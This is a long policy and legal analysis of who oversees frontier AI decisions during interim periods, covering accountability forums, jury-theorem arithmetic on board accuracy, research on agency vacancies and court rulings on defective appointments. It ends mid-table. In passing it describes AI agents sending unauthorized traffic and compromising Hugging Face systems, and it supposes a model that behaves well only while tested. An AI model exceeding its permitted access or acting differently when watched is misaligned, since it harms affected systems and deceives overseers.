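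GAO carefully answered a narrow legal question, but House members probably also wanted to know whether the right people were running FEMA. GAO expressly did not decide whether Richardson's appointment had followed the department's own succession order. GAO's Vacancies Act work would cover even less for an AI body, because it doesn't apply to CAISI's director or to a White House request to a company. Congress could still ask GAO for an ordinary audit of how the government tests models.

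**Inspectors general** investigate from inside a department. The two who examined Warren's role could ask the Treasury for delegation orders and get a reply from its general counsel, which few reporters could have done. Inspectors general have less reach when a decision involves several departments and the White House. Their posts are also often empty. O'Connell (2025) cites a GAO study of 32 Senate-confirmed inspector general posts over ten years, which found 62 vacancies, with eleven posts having vacancies that lasted more than three years. Congress has since restricted who can fill in for an inspector general. But the Vacancies Act's main penalty, that an improper stand-in's actions have no legal effect, does not apply to these posts, according to Brannon and Wilhelm's *The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998* (2025).

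**Courts** can overturn a decision, which makes them the strongest forum on this list. But they usually need a final decision and a person with the right to sue, and they rarely review a choice not to enforce a rule. They are therefore better placed to review an order blocking a model than a decision to allow one.

**The press** uncovers informal decisions that other forums miss. Much of what the public knows about the White House's objection to wider Mythos access came from reporters' anonymous sources. Mendelson notes that Health Secretary Tom Price and Environmental Protection Agency head Scott Pruitt left office after press coverage exposed abuses. Both held very prominent posts, though, and she thinks publicity is a weaker check below the Cabinet and in a president's second term. O'Connell describes three experiments on whether public opinion could discourage presidents from using acting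 officials. Respondents seemed to punish the White House only for particular scandals, so a president is unlikely to lose much public support merely because an AI unit has no permanent director.

Whistleblowers can report objections that the official record leaves out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives." His warning received wide attention, but no one at the company was obliged to answer him. A current employee may know more about a particular decision but has more to lose by speaking.

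These substitutes work best together. A reporter may uncover a decision, a committee may demand an explanation for it, and a court or a superior may change it. If the reporter never hears of the decision, the others may not know there is anything to review.

### The case for the stand-in

Mendelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Effects of Senate Confirmation Delays in the Agencies*, argues that senior civil servants serving as acting officials can know more about enforcement and carrying out programs than the political generalists they replace. In the later article, she adds that professional norms can restrain a bad decision, mainly when the acting official is a career civil servant or needs civil servants' help to carry it out.

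Her defense is limited. She says confirmation delays have few benefits, and that these may disappear if the acting official is a recent political arrival. She would generally allow unconfirmed acting officials 30 days in Cabinet-level posts and 120 days in lower ones, with more time once the President has sent the Senate a nomination. Her argument supports letting an experienced CAISSI scientist run tests for a few months, but only weakly supports letting White House staff decide on releases indefinitely.

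Even a full board can fail at oversight, by hesitating or by leaving too much to the company it is supposed to check. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on who can stop a frontier AI project, gives an example of each. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. American aviation regulators let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

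Still, an identifiable body is better placed to learn from a failure. The Swiss regulator had to consider what had gone wrong, and concluded that it needed stronger powers. Bovens treats this kind of learning as one of the main purposes of accountability. It is hard to see who would learn from a mistaken White House request if no one admits making it.

More forums would not always help. Bovens warns that very strict control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies," and an official facing an urgent cyber threat can't satisfy five sets of investigators before acting. It would be more sensible to require a short written explanation and name a forum that must review it soon afterwards.

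### Authority that comes too late

Nearly all these forums examine decisions already made. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned with whether anyone can still change the outcome. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action in time, with someone accountable if they fail. The right to publish a critical report does not meet this definition.

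Interim decisions on AI can end quickly. OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back for 13 days. House members wrote to the Commerce Department six days after the Fable 5 letter, but Kessler's hearing took place after Lutnick had withdrawn the restrictions. A GAO decision that took as long as its FEMA decision would have come more than a year after access returned.

Scrutiny that comes after a decision can still affect the next one. Bovens points out that officials who expect questions often change their plans beforehand. But they have to believe that someone will find out what they decided, which is another reason to worry about decisions that leave no record.

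Delay can also happen inside a company with full access to its own systems. Engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorized traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. By then, agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to say in advance which checks they must finish before taking the next step. They call unresolved problems that carry over into the next generation "review debt." A new AI board would start with a lot of review debt, because companies would have released several generations of models before the board first met.

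Rosenbacke and colleagues say that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. That is a fair description of private evaluators, but the June letter is an important exception, since Lutnick stopped two models within hours. He had the power that Rosenbacke and colleagues consider missing. They also want anyone with that power to have to explain its use and face possible consequences.

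Their proposals are plausible but untested for AI. They cite fifty older safeguards in support, from football referees to bank supervision, but chose these as illustrations, so the examples can't show how often such safeguards work. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

The proposal that would be easiest to adopt is for the decision-maker to record, before acting, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be stopped and undone. This would not need a new body or a new law. Officials could keep sensitive details secret, but not the existence of the record. A record of the GPT-5.6 request might have taken a page, and Congress would have known which officials to contact.

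## Error: what a board would add, and what studies of vacant posts found

Officials can keep a full record of an interim decision, explain it to Congress and still be wrong about the AI system. They can make a wrong approval, by allowing a system they should have stopped, or a wrong restriction, by stopping one they should have allowed. Doing nothing can produce either error. For example, if developers are free to release models unless someone objects, failing to object to a dangerous model is a wrong approval.

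A procedural error, by contrast, means that the wrong person decided, or that the right person broke the rules for deciding, perhaps by refusing to hear the developer. A board can follow every rule and still approve a dangerous model, and an official with no authority can be correct to block one. If the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was as minor as Anthropic reported, the June controls were a wrong restriction, even if the Commerce Department read export law correctly. If attackers had been about to exploit a serious weakness, blocking the model would have been the right result even if the department had misread the law.

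The share of correct decisions is a poor way to compare decision-makers. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous. An official who approved everything would be right 95% of the time and would miss every dangerous model. Wrongly approving a dangerous model is also easier to notice than wrongly blocking a safe one. An attack that investigators trace to an approved model will make the news, but nobody sees what a blocked model would have done. An official who mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to restrict too much, while a task force that has promised to avoid "overregulation" may have a reason to restrict too little.

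### What more members add

A common argument for giving a decision to a board is that several people make fewer mistakes than one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, put this in mathematical form in 1785. His jury theorem is about a group that chooses between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the members' mistakes are statistically independent. Under those assumptions, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and gets ever closer to certainty. (The group needs an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

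If each member of a board of five is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three members are right (about 31%), exactly four (36%) and all five (17%). The board is wrong in 16% of cases and a single member in 30%, so the board nearly halves the errors. A board of three such members would be right 78% of the time, and a board of eleven 92%.

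The same arithmetic makes a board of poor judges worse than any one of its members. If each of the five is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 41% of the time, and a coin toss would be more accurate than either. Even good judges can be right less than half the time on a particular kind of case, such as a trial in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. An AI model that behaved well only when tested could mislead a board of experts in the same way.

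A board can also choose which error to avoid by changing the number of votes it needs for approval. With the same five members, each right 70% of the time about dangerous and safe models alike, the results would be:

| Who decides | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 30% | 30% |
| Board, three votes needed to approve | 16% | 16% |
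| Board, four votes needed | 3% | 47% |
| Board, all five votes needed | 0.2% | 83% |

These figures assume that members vote the same way under any voting rule, but a member who knows that one objection will block a model may hesitate to object. Still, a lone official has no voting rule to adjust and can only demand stronger evidence of safety before approving a model, which also means approving fewer unsafe models but blocking more safe ones.

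Real members aren't equally good, and weaker ones can make a board worse. Suppose a scientist who is right 80% of the time gains two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three would be right only about 74% of the time. A very capable stand-in could therefore do better than the board that eventually takes over. But that is hard to know in advance, especially when few people have a checkable record of judging frontier models.

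The theorem also applies only when the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is voting. Whether a model can help a beginner write working attack code has such an answer, but how much of that risk to accept is partly a question of values. If some members vote on whether a model is dangerous and others on whether its benefits outweigh the danger, we learn less from counting their votes.

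### Shared evidence and shared incentives

Independence is the jury theorem's least realistic assumption. Members who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they all read the same misleading report. Dietrich and List (2004) showed in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that, as such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. That probability is usually below 100%, and adding jurors doesn't raise it, because a larger jury can only correct individual misreadings of the evidence.

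For example, suppose a developer's safety file points to the right answer 80% of the time, and each of five board members interprets it correctly five times out of six. Each member is then right 70% of the time, as before. But the majority is right only about 78% of the time, not 84%, and a board of any size would be right less than 80% of the time.

This matters a lot for frontier models because developers hold much of the information about them. A five-member board that relied on the developer's tests would gain less from its size than the simple theorem suggests. It might gain more from a second set of tests, run by people who chose their own methods. A lone official could also order those tests, if the law or the developer allowed it.

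Members also influence each other. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve new drugs. Members voted one after another until 2007, and have voted simultaneously since then. Newham and Midjord (2019) used this change in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* to estimate how often members followed the votes before theirs. They estimated that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that about 9% of votes under the old system were cast this way. The effect was small enough that the committees still had considerable value, and switching to simultaneous voting took little effort.

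Shared incentives could do similar damage if, for example, every member of an AI board hoped to work for a developer later. But the evidence from drug committees is mixed. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Golec found that members whose financial ties to drug companies met the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but members whose ties met a broader definition were less likely to. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than conflicts did. So we can't assume that a conflict always pushes votes toward the industry, or that a committee loses nothing by removing conflicted experts.

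The jury theorem covers voting but not discussion, which is one of the main reasons to have a board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discussion as a trade-off, because sharing what they know gives members more information but also makes their judgments more alike. A cybersecurity specialist and a biologist can probably learn more from each other than two people from the same laboratory can.

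An interim decision-maker can get some of these benefits without a board. A Commerce Secretary could ask several testers for separate written opinions before any of them sees the others' answers, and make sure they don't all rely on the developer's file. This wouldn't give the Secretary a board's authority, but accuracy depends more on independent judgments than on official positions.

### The cost of waiting for a board

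While people wait for a board, the legal default applies to every model, so whether waiting is worthwhile depends partly on how often that default is right.

Suppose that developers replace a model after a year and that the default is right half the time. An official who decides immediately, and is right 70% of the time, leaves the wrong outcome in place for an average of 3.6 months. Waiting for the five-member board would be better only if the board opened within about five months. Better still, the official could decide now and the board could reconsider when it opens, if it can still undo the decision. But if the default were right 80% of the time, this official would do more harm than good by stepping in.

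The example unrealistically treats every month of error as equally harmful. A dangerous model can do most of its damage in a week, while a two-week delay to a safe model may do its users very little harm. Still, the example helps explain why "wait for the experts" and "somebody has to act" can both be sensible advice. People who disagree about an interim decision may actually disagree about the default.

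The evidence on delay in ordinary agencies is suggestive but not strong. *Bureaucratic Vacancies* (O'Connell, 2025) reviews research that links gaps in agency leadership to less rulemaking, but O'Connell says this research doesn't establish that the gaps are the cause. She also describes a study of 41 American government failures between 2001 and 2014, in which vacancies and appointment delays contributed to eight. Other researchers found that delays in confirming leaders at the Federal Emergency Management Agency slowed the national plan that divided responsibilities in a major hurricane. Officials were then poorly prepared for Hurricane Katrina. These cases show how a vacancy can do harm, but researchers chose them because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often vacancies are harmful.

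### How executives rate agencies with vacant top posts

Larger studies compare many agencies. Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, used a 2020 survey of political appointees and senior career managers in the US government. The survey targeted 16,232 people, and 1,485 (9.1%) completed it. Respondents rated how effectively their agency carried out its mission, on a scale from 1 to 5.

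Piper and Lewis averaged the answers for 77 agencies that had Senate-confirmed heads and at least five respondents. They counted how long each top job had lacked a confirmed holder between President Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and the start of the survey in June 2020. The average was 17 months. An acting official usually did the job in the meantime, so the study mostly compares confirmed leaders with acting ones rather than with no leader at all.

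Agencies' ratings were 0.07 to 0.13 points lower for each additional year of vacancy, depending on which other differences between agencies the researchers took into account. Agencies with a post vacant for the whole period had ratings 0.25 to 0.46 points lower.

Researchers usually judge such a gap against the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the agencies' ratings were, which was 0.49 points. Piper and Lewis say that vacancies of three to four years were associated with ratings about one standard deviation lower, which would take an agency from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom sixth. That figure is the top of their range of estimates, and the bottom is about half a standard deviation. The lowest estimate came from a model with no factors other than vacancies, and it wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

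The survey also gives some idea of why ratings might fall. In agencies with long vacancies, respondents were less satisfied with their agency and less likely to agree that it was investing in its future. They also reported less effort by political appointees and congressional committees to make sure the agency had what it needed. There was no clear difference in how urgently people worked. Piper and Lewis's explanation is that stand-ins avoid long projects because they expect to leave soon, and everyone else waits to see who comes next.

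People may be poor judges of their own agency. In *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (2025), Richardson, Piper and Lewis instead used the part of the survey in which executives rated other agencies, mostly ones they worked with closely. They combined 4,555 ratings into scores for 142 agencies, adjusting for some raters being harsher than others. Their main comparison covered 125 agencies.

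The researchers found a similar pattern. A vacancy lasting from the inauguration to the survey was associated with a score about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower. Partisanship didn't explain the result. Republicans rated agencies under President Trump slightly higher than Democrats did, but they broadly agreed on which agencies were doing well. Excluding the agencies on which the parties clearly disagreed made the estimated effect slightly larger.

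The study also found that most of the estimated loss came in the first two years of a vacancy, after which scores stopped falling and perhaps began to recover. Richardson and colleagues suggest that staff and outside groups eventually stop waiting and treat the acting leader as the real one. For vacancies of equal length, agencies that had gone through more changes of leader scored higher, though the earlier study found no clear effect of such changes. Any harm therefore seems to come from long periods without a confirmed leader and not simply from frequent change.

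### Findings of no harm, or of benefit

Other research gives a milder picture. Rutherford and Hameduddin (2023), in *Vacancies among appointees in US federal agencies*, studied job satisfaction and plans to leave among upper-level federal employees. According to O'Connell, they combined six government-wide employee surveys with vacancy data from 42 agencies. When a top post was vacant, employees were marginally more satisfied and somewhat less likely to say they planned to move to another federal job.

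Grossmann (2024), in *How Bureaucrats deal with political chaos above*, asked Rutherford whether this meant there was little wrong with vacancies. She said she wouldn't go that far, but that people might have less to worry about in this area. She suggested that career staff might feel less political pressure and have more freedom to use their expertise. She also said that people who say they intend to leave don't always go.

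Her result seems to contradict the finding that long vacancies went with lower satisfaction, but Rutherford's data end before the first Trump administration, while the 2020 survey took place during it. Rutherford and Hameduddin also looked at whether there was a vacancy, whereas Piper and Lewis looked at how long it lasted. Perhaps senior staff enjoy a few months in charge and become discouraged after three years, but neither study followed the same people long enough to test that.

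O'Connell reports a survey of inspectors general that also found temporary status had little effect on most of their work. All but one of the acting inspectors general said it made no difference to their office's ability to plan and carry out its work, but a quarter of their employees said it did harm. That difference is a good reason not to rely only on stand-ins' assessments of their own work.

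Government Executive's *Acting Inspectors General Can Get More Done Than You Might Think* (2018) reports that in each area employees were asked about, at least 44% said an acting leader made no difference. In the area where that share was lowest, about 36% reported a negative effect, as did four of the nine acting inspectors general. One of the nine thought the vacancy had improved the office's planning. Two said they were reluctant to make changes that a permanent successor couldn't easily reverse. Most respondents worried that an acting inspector general would at least look less independent.

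All these American studies rely on survey responses. Wightman, Fernandez and Rutherford (2022), in *Job Vacancy and Organizational Performance*, measured services directly, using data on South African local governments from 2011 to 2015. They examined how vacancies among senior managers and lower-level employees affected people's access to water, sewerage, electricity and waste collection. Vacancies affected access, but whether those among managers or lower-level employees mattered more depended on the service, including how labor-intensive it was and whether the government had outsourced it.

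For AI, this is a reason not to focus on the person at the top. A testing unit with a distinguished director and no engineers may do worse than one with good engineers and an acting director.

### Do vacancies cause the low ratings?

A struggling agency may be hard to staff, because good candidates may turn down the job or senators may fight over a nominee. In that case, poor performance would cause the vacancy, not the other way round.

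Piper and Lewis tested this with ratings of agencies' workforces from 2014, before the vacancies they studied. Agencies with weaker workforces were estimated to have longer vacancies later, but the difference wasn't clear. With so few agencies, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also got similar results when they looked only at agencies with highly skilled staff.

Neglect could also explain the lower ratings. A president who cares little about an agency may nominate nobody and let its budget shrink, and the ratings would then fall even if the vacancy itself did no harm. Both studies accounted for whether an agency handled one of President Trump's campaign priorities. This is a sensible but crude measure of his interest, because a president can care about an agency he never mentioned in a campaign or lose interest in one he did.

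Piper and Lewis also calculated that, to eliminate their estimated effect, a factor they had missed would have to explain about a quarter of the remaining differences in both vacancy length and performance, which would make it a very important one. But a factor that explained only about 5% of each would make the effect statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it is easy to imagine one of that size.

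The survey's ratings are also perceptions. Among agencies with confirmed heads, executives' ratings of their own agency had a correlation of only 0.15 (1 would be perfect agreement) with ordinary employees' views of how it performed during the pandemic, and 0.28 with outsiders' ratings of its workforce. Piper and Lewis argue that executives in agencies with vacancies would tend to inflate their ratings, because those executives are more likely to be in charge. If so, the true harm is greater than the estimate. But demoralized people may give low marks to everything, which would make the estimate overstate the harm.

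The ratings by outsiders are the best answer to that problem, though outsiders know which agencies have acting heads and may mark them down for it. The two studies also use the same survey, cover the same presidency and have two researchers in common. Just as two board members who read the same file add less than two who did their own tests, the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be.

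Long vacancies probably harm agencies somewhat, but it is quite uncertain how much. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies on Federal Agency* (2024) makes a stronger claim. Piper wrote that summary for the Partnership for Public Service, which helped with the survey and wants to reform the confirmation process. The academic articles make more cautious claims and mostly describe a correlation.

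The studies also don't prove that Senate confirmation makes someone a better leader. Piper and Lewis cite earlier research in which programs run by career officials did better than similar ones run by political appointees. A permanent career head might be better than either a confirmed appointee or a stand-in, and Congress can still choose which kind of leader a new AI regulator will have.

### What carries over to an AI body that never had a head

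None of these studies covered an organization that had never had a head. Someone standing in for an AI board that doesn't exist may lack the staff and procedures that these agencies kept, so the harm could easily be greater than the estimates suggest, though the studies don't show by how much.

We can also learn little from these studies about the American bodies that matter most for AI today. The head of the Commerce Department's AI testing unit doesn't need Senate confirmation, and both studies of agency ratings counted vacancies only in posts that do. For commissions, they counted the months without a confirmed chair, not the months without a quorum. A commission that has lost its chair can often still vote, so the results are a poor guide to one that lacks a quorum.

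The explanations proposed in these studies apply to AI oversight better than the numbers do. A stand-in who expects an AI regulator to open in 18 months has little reason to begin a three-year program to build better tests. Congress may hold back money until it knows who will spend it, and skilled engineers may not want to join an office with an uncertain future.

The finding that the harm levels off could be encouraging if the interim period is long. If people eventually treat a temporary arrangement as the real one, its leader can begin long projects and win outside support. This would require an organization that can adapt, such as a testing unit whose staff stay in place. Officials who meet for each new model and then return to their other jobs would have much less chance to learn.

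The research suggests that many stand-ins avoid large or lasting changes. This caution doesn't necessarily make their decisions safe, because its effect depends on the default. An official who hesitates to intervene will tend to make wrong approvals where developers can release models freely, and wrong restrictions where each release needs permission. Other stand-ins aren't cautious. Howard Lutnick, for example, took the most drastic step available against Fable 5 within days of its release.

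An agency's performance is also different from the accuracy of its decisions. A well-run agency can still make wrong decisions, and slow work, unhappy staff and a lack of money need not stop an agency from judging most cases correctly. One study that O'Connell cites found that US attorneys' offices with higher staff turnover had lower output, measured as total prison sentences per prosecutor. That measure would include sentences given to innocent people, so higher output doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions.

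No published study appears to have compared how often interim and regular decision-makers are right. O'Connell's review of the research on performance doesn't cite one. She lists more basic questions as open, including whether agencies do worse during vacancies because their leaders are unconfirmed, because they work under delegations, or for some other reason. So there is no firm evidence that an interim decision on a frontier model is more likely to be wrong, and no evidence-based figure for how much more likely.

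Such a study would be difficult but probably possible. Canen (2024) presented research that uses transcripts of FDA advisory committee meetings from 2007 to 2020 to estimate the probability that the committees' recommendations were correct. Someone could try a similar method on decisions by acting and confirmed officials. They would have to allow for the possibility that acting officials leave the hardest cases to their successors, which would make the acting officials look more accurate than they are.

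Blocking an AI model also leaves little evidence about whether the decision was right. Officials could collect better evidence now by asking each tester to write down, before a release, how likely the model is to cause a particular kind of harm. They could then compare these forecasts with what happened after they approved a model, and keep testing blocked models in secure conditions. A new board would then at least know which testers had made accurate forecasts.

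## Whether courts let interim decisions stand

Courts can cancel an interim decision that was right about an AI model and uphold one that was wrong, because judges mainly examine whether the person who made the decision had the legal power to make it. If that person did not, judges must also decide what happens to the decision and to people who have since relied on it.

A void decision has no legal effect from the start, while a voidable one binds people until a court sets it aside and becomes secure if nobody challenges it in time. Suppose an official with a defective appointment fines an AI developer. If the fine is void, the company never owed the money and might reclaim it years later. If it is voidable, the company must pay unless it goes to court before the deadline. The difference is smaller in practice, because a company that ignores a fine it considers void risks a judge disagreeing.

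Courts can also uphold a decision under the de facto officer doctrine, which allows the acts of someone who openly held an office to stand even though the appointment was defective. Someone collecting a permit can't be expected to check the official's appointment papers first.

### No office, no officer

The doctrine has a limit that matters for bodies that don't exist yet. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an 1867 Tennessee law that replaced the justices of the peace who ran Shelby County with a board of commissioners. The board bought $300,000 of railroad stock with county bonds. Tennessee's highest court later held that the law was unconstitutional and that the board had never lawfully existed.

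An investor with 29 of the bonds sued for payment, arguing that the commissioners were at least de facto officers. The Supreme Court disagreed, because "a public office can exist only by force of law" and nobody can hold an office that doesn't exist. The investor lost, although the county had been paying interest on the bonds for years.

In *Norton*, the Court distinguished a series of cases in which the office legally existed but the person holding it had come to it improperly. Tennessee had once appointed a judge who was under the minimum age of thirty, and his rulings were binding until he was removed. Five years later, in *In re Manning*, the Supreme Court upheld a Wisconsin prisoner's sentence because the court that sentenced him lawfully existed and its judge was at least a de facto judge.

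Under the de facto officer doctrine, a court may let an AI safety board member's past decisions stand even if the member's appointment turns out to be defective. The doctrine can't help anyone who claims to use the powers of a board that Congress hasn't created.

In two of the cases discussed in *Norton*, officers were chosen before their offices existed, as could happen under an AI law with a delayed start. The governor of Massachusetts appointed a sheriff for Hampden County before the law creating the county took effect, and Michigan voters elected officers for a new county too early. In both cases the officers acted once the county existed, and the courts accepted them as de facto officers. Appointing the members of an AI board early therefore shouldn't invalidate what they do after it opens, but these cases don't support decisions they make before then.

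The Supreme Court has since softened *Norton*'s view that an unconstitutional law is as ineffective as if it had never been passed. In *Chicot County Drainage District v. Baxter State Bank* (1940), bondholders tried to escape a debt settlement that a court had approved under a law later held unconstitutional. They lost because they had taken part in the original case without challenging the law's constitutionality.

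*Norton* also doesn't apply to officials who use their own powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on export control law, so a court would have asked whether that law authorized the letter.

### Defective appointments

The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs the appointment of "officers of the United States", who hold continuing posts with significant federal authority. Senior officers need Senate confirmation. For junior officers, Congress may instead let the President alone, a court or a department head make the appointment.

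Courts give temporary officials some leeway. In *United States v. Eaton* (1898), which concerned a man filling in for a sick American consul in Siam, the Supreme Court approved acting service "under special and temporary conditions". The Congressional Research Service notes that it is still unsettled how far the ruling covers acting officials under the modern Vacancies Act.

The Supreme Court was lenient in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congressional leaders had chosen four of the Federal Election Commission's six voting members, and the Court held that a commission appointed this way could not make rules or enforce the law. But it let the commission's past acts stand, gave Congress 30 days to fix the problem, and allowed the commission to keep operating during that time, which fell in a presidential election year.

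In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Court was much stricter. James Ryder, a Coast Guard member, had appealed his court-martial conviction to a panel that included two civilian judges with invalid appointments. A higher military court accepted that the appointments were invalid but upheld the panel's decision under the de facto officer doctrine. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed and gave Ryder a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. It reasoned that people would have little incentive to challenge a bad appointment if winning got them nothing. The ruling would affect only about seven to ten other pending cases.

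*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) went a little further. A judge employed by the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. The commission's staff had chosen the judge, although the commissioners should have appointed him. The Supreme Court ruled that Lucia was entitled to a new hearing because he had objected during the proceedings. It also required a different judge, because the first had already decided the case.

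Both men won only a new hearing. A developer that successfully challenged the appointment of an AI board's members would probably get the same result, while its model stayed blocked or returned to the default set by law.

The developer would be wise to object as early as possible, though courts sometimes excuse a delay. In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), the Supreme Court let people who had been denied disability benefits challenge the appointment of the agency's judges in court, even though they had not raised the objection before the agency. Those judges could not have fixed their own appointments, so objecting earlier would have achieved nothing.

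### Boards without enough valid members

In late 2007 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between employers and unions, had four members and expected to lose two of them. It needed three for a quorum. Before those two left, the board delegated its powers to a group of three members, one of whom was about to leave. The remaining two then acted as a quorum of that group and decided nearly 600 cases over 27 months.

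The Supreme Court held in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), by five votes to four, that two members of the National Labor Relations Board had no power to decide cases on their own. Any group to which the board delegated its powers had to keep three members. The majority accepted that the board had been trying to stay open, but said Congress could easily allow a two-member board if it wanted one.

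The ruling cast doubt on all roughly 600 decisions, but fewer than a hundred were still on appeal. In most of the others, the parties had already complied, settled or run out of time to appeal.

The law is less clear on whether staff can keep using powers that a board delegated before it lost its quorum. In *Laurel Baye Healthcare v. NLRB* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, compared a board to an employer whose agent loses authority when the employer dies. On that reasoning, all staff delegations would end when the board loses its quorum. The Supreme Court said in a footnote to *New Process Steel* that its ruling did not cast doubt on delegations to staff such as the NLRB's regional directors.

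The Washington court returned to the issue in *UC Health v. NLRB* (2015). A regional director had run a union election while the board had no quorum, and the employer wanted the result thrown out. The court upheld the result because a separate part of the law allowed delegation to regional directors, and a restored board could still review their decisions. However, the judges deferred to the NLRB's interpretation of an ambiguous law, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so another court might now read the law differently.

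*UC Health* helps an existing board that expects to lose members, such as the privacy board that adopted rules for its own absence. The staff of a new AI board that has never had a quorum can't rely on it and would need to get their powers directly from Congress.

A board can also seem to have a quorum when it doesn't. In January 2012, on the day he made his recess appointment to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, President Obama filled three NLRB seats the same way. The Constitution lets a president make appointments without a Senate vote while the Senate is in recess, but the Senate was holding brief sessions every three days. An NLRB panel that included two of the new members then ruled against Noel Canning, a soft-drink bottler in Washington State.

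In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), all nine justices agreed that three recess appointments to the National Labor Relations Board were invalid. The majority's reason was that a three-day Senate recess was too short to allow them. Without those members the board had no quorum, so its order against the company could not stand. Hundreds of its other decisions had the same defect. The de facto officer doctrine, which can validate the acts of officials whose appointments were defective, did not validate the order, even though the new members had openly served in real posts.

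### When only the rule on firing is unlawful

Courts treat officials who were properly appointed but had too much protection from being fired very differently from officials who were improperly appointed. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) concerned the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Shareholders wanted to undo an agreement that sent nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury, on the ground that the law allowed the President to fire the agency's director only for cause.

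The Supreme Court agreed that this restriction was unconstitutional, but it did not treat the agency's actions as void. The confirmed directors who carried out the agreement had been properly appointed and had authority to act. The shareholders therefore had to show that the restriction itself had harmed them, for example because the President had wanted to fire a director and could not. The shareholders could not show this when the case went back to the lower courts.

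If Congress created an independent AI commission with a similar restriction, a developer could probably get the restriction struck down without getting the commission's decision about its model reversed.

### The Vacancies Act's penalty clause

Under the Vacancies Act, if an acting official breaks its rules, any action the official takes in performing a "function or duty" of the vacant post has "no force or effect", and the agency may not ratify it later.

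The clause's reach depends on the definition of "function or duty". It covers a duty only if a law or regulation requires that particular officer, "and only that officer", to perform it. Judges have read those words in two ways.

Suppose a future law requires the Director of AI Safety to approve each new model, and another law lets the Commerce Secretary delegate any task within the department. The Director leaves, and an acting director serving past the time limit approves a model. On the narrow reading, the approval stands because the Secretary could have delegated the task to someone else, even if he never did. On the broad reading, the approval is void because the law gave the task only to the Director and nobody had delegated it.

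The executive branch, GAO and most courts that have considered the question have favored the narrow reading. One appeals court that adopted this reading admitted that it makes the Act's scope "vanishingly small", since officials can delegate most of their duties. The broad reading fits the Act's purpose better, because Congress wanted to stop agencies from using general delegation laws to avoid the Senate. The text also gives the broad reading some support. For example, if a regulation reserved a duty for an officer at any time in the 180 days before the vacancy, the agency can't escape the penalty by rewriting the regulation afterwards.

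A patent dispute, *Arthrex v. Smith & Nephew*, illustrates the narrow reading. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that the Patent Office's director could consider reviewing a decision, but the posts of director and deputy director were empty. The commissioner for patents, whom the Senate had not confirmed, used powers delegated by the director to refuse the review. In 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, let the refusal stand because the director could delegate that task.

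*L.M.-M. v. Cuccinelli* (2020) reached the opposite result. As acting head of the immigration service, Ken Cuccinelli had given asylum seekers less time to prepare for their first interview. A trial judge in Washington held that he had no right to the acting role because he had become "first assistant" through a job created for him after the vacancy opened. The judge adopted the broad reading and set aside the written directives. He also canceled the negative interview results of the asylum seekers who had sued, but declined to reopen the cases of others who had gone through the same process but had not sued.

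A few posts are exempt from the penalty clause, including the NLRB's general counsel, who decides which employers and unions to prosecute. President Obama made Lafe Solomon acting general counsel in 2010 and nominated him for the permanent job in January 2011. The Vacancies Act generally bars a nominee from serving as the acting official unless they had been first assistant for 90 days beforehand, which Solomon had not been.

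An ambulance company, SW General, raised this point in defending against a complaint issued during Solomon's service. Because the penalty clause didn't apply, the Washington appeals court treated the complaint as voidable, and it set the complaint aside. It doubted that an employer who had failed to object in time would also succeed. The Supreme Court agreed in *NLRB v. SW General* (2017) that Solomon's service had become unlawful once he was nominated.

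### The US attorneys

The most important recent rulings concern US attorneys, the Senate-confirmed chief federal prosecutors in each judicial district. In 2025 the Trump administration used several methods to install its preferred candidates without confirmation. Courts found each of these four appointments unlawful but didn't treat the resulting cases alike:

| Official and district | Ruling | What happened to the cases |
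|---|---|---|
| Lindsey Halligan, Eastern Virginia | Trial judge, November 2025 | The judge dismissed the indictments of James Comey and Letitia James |
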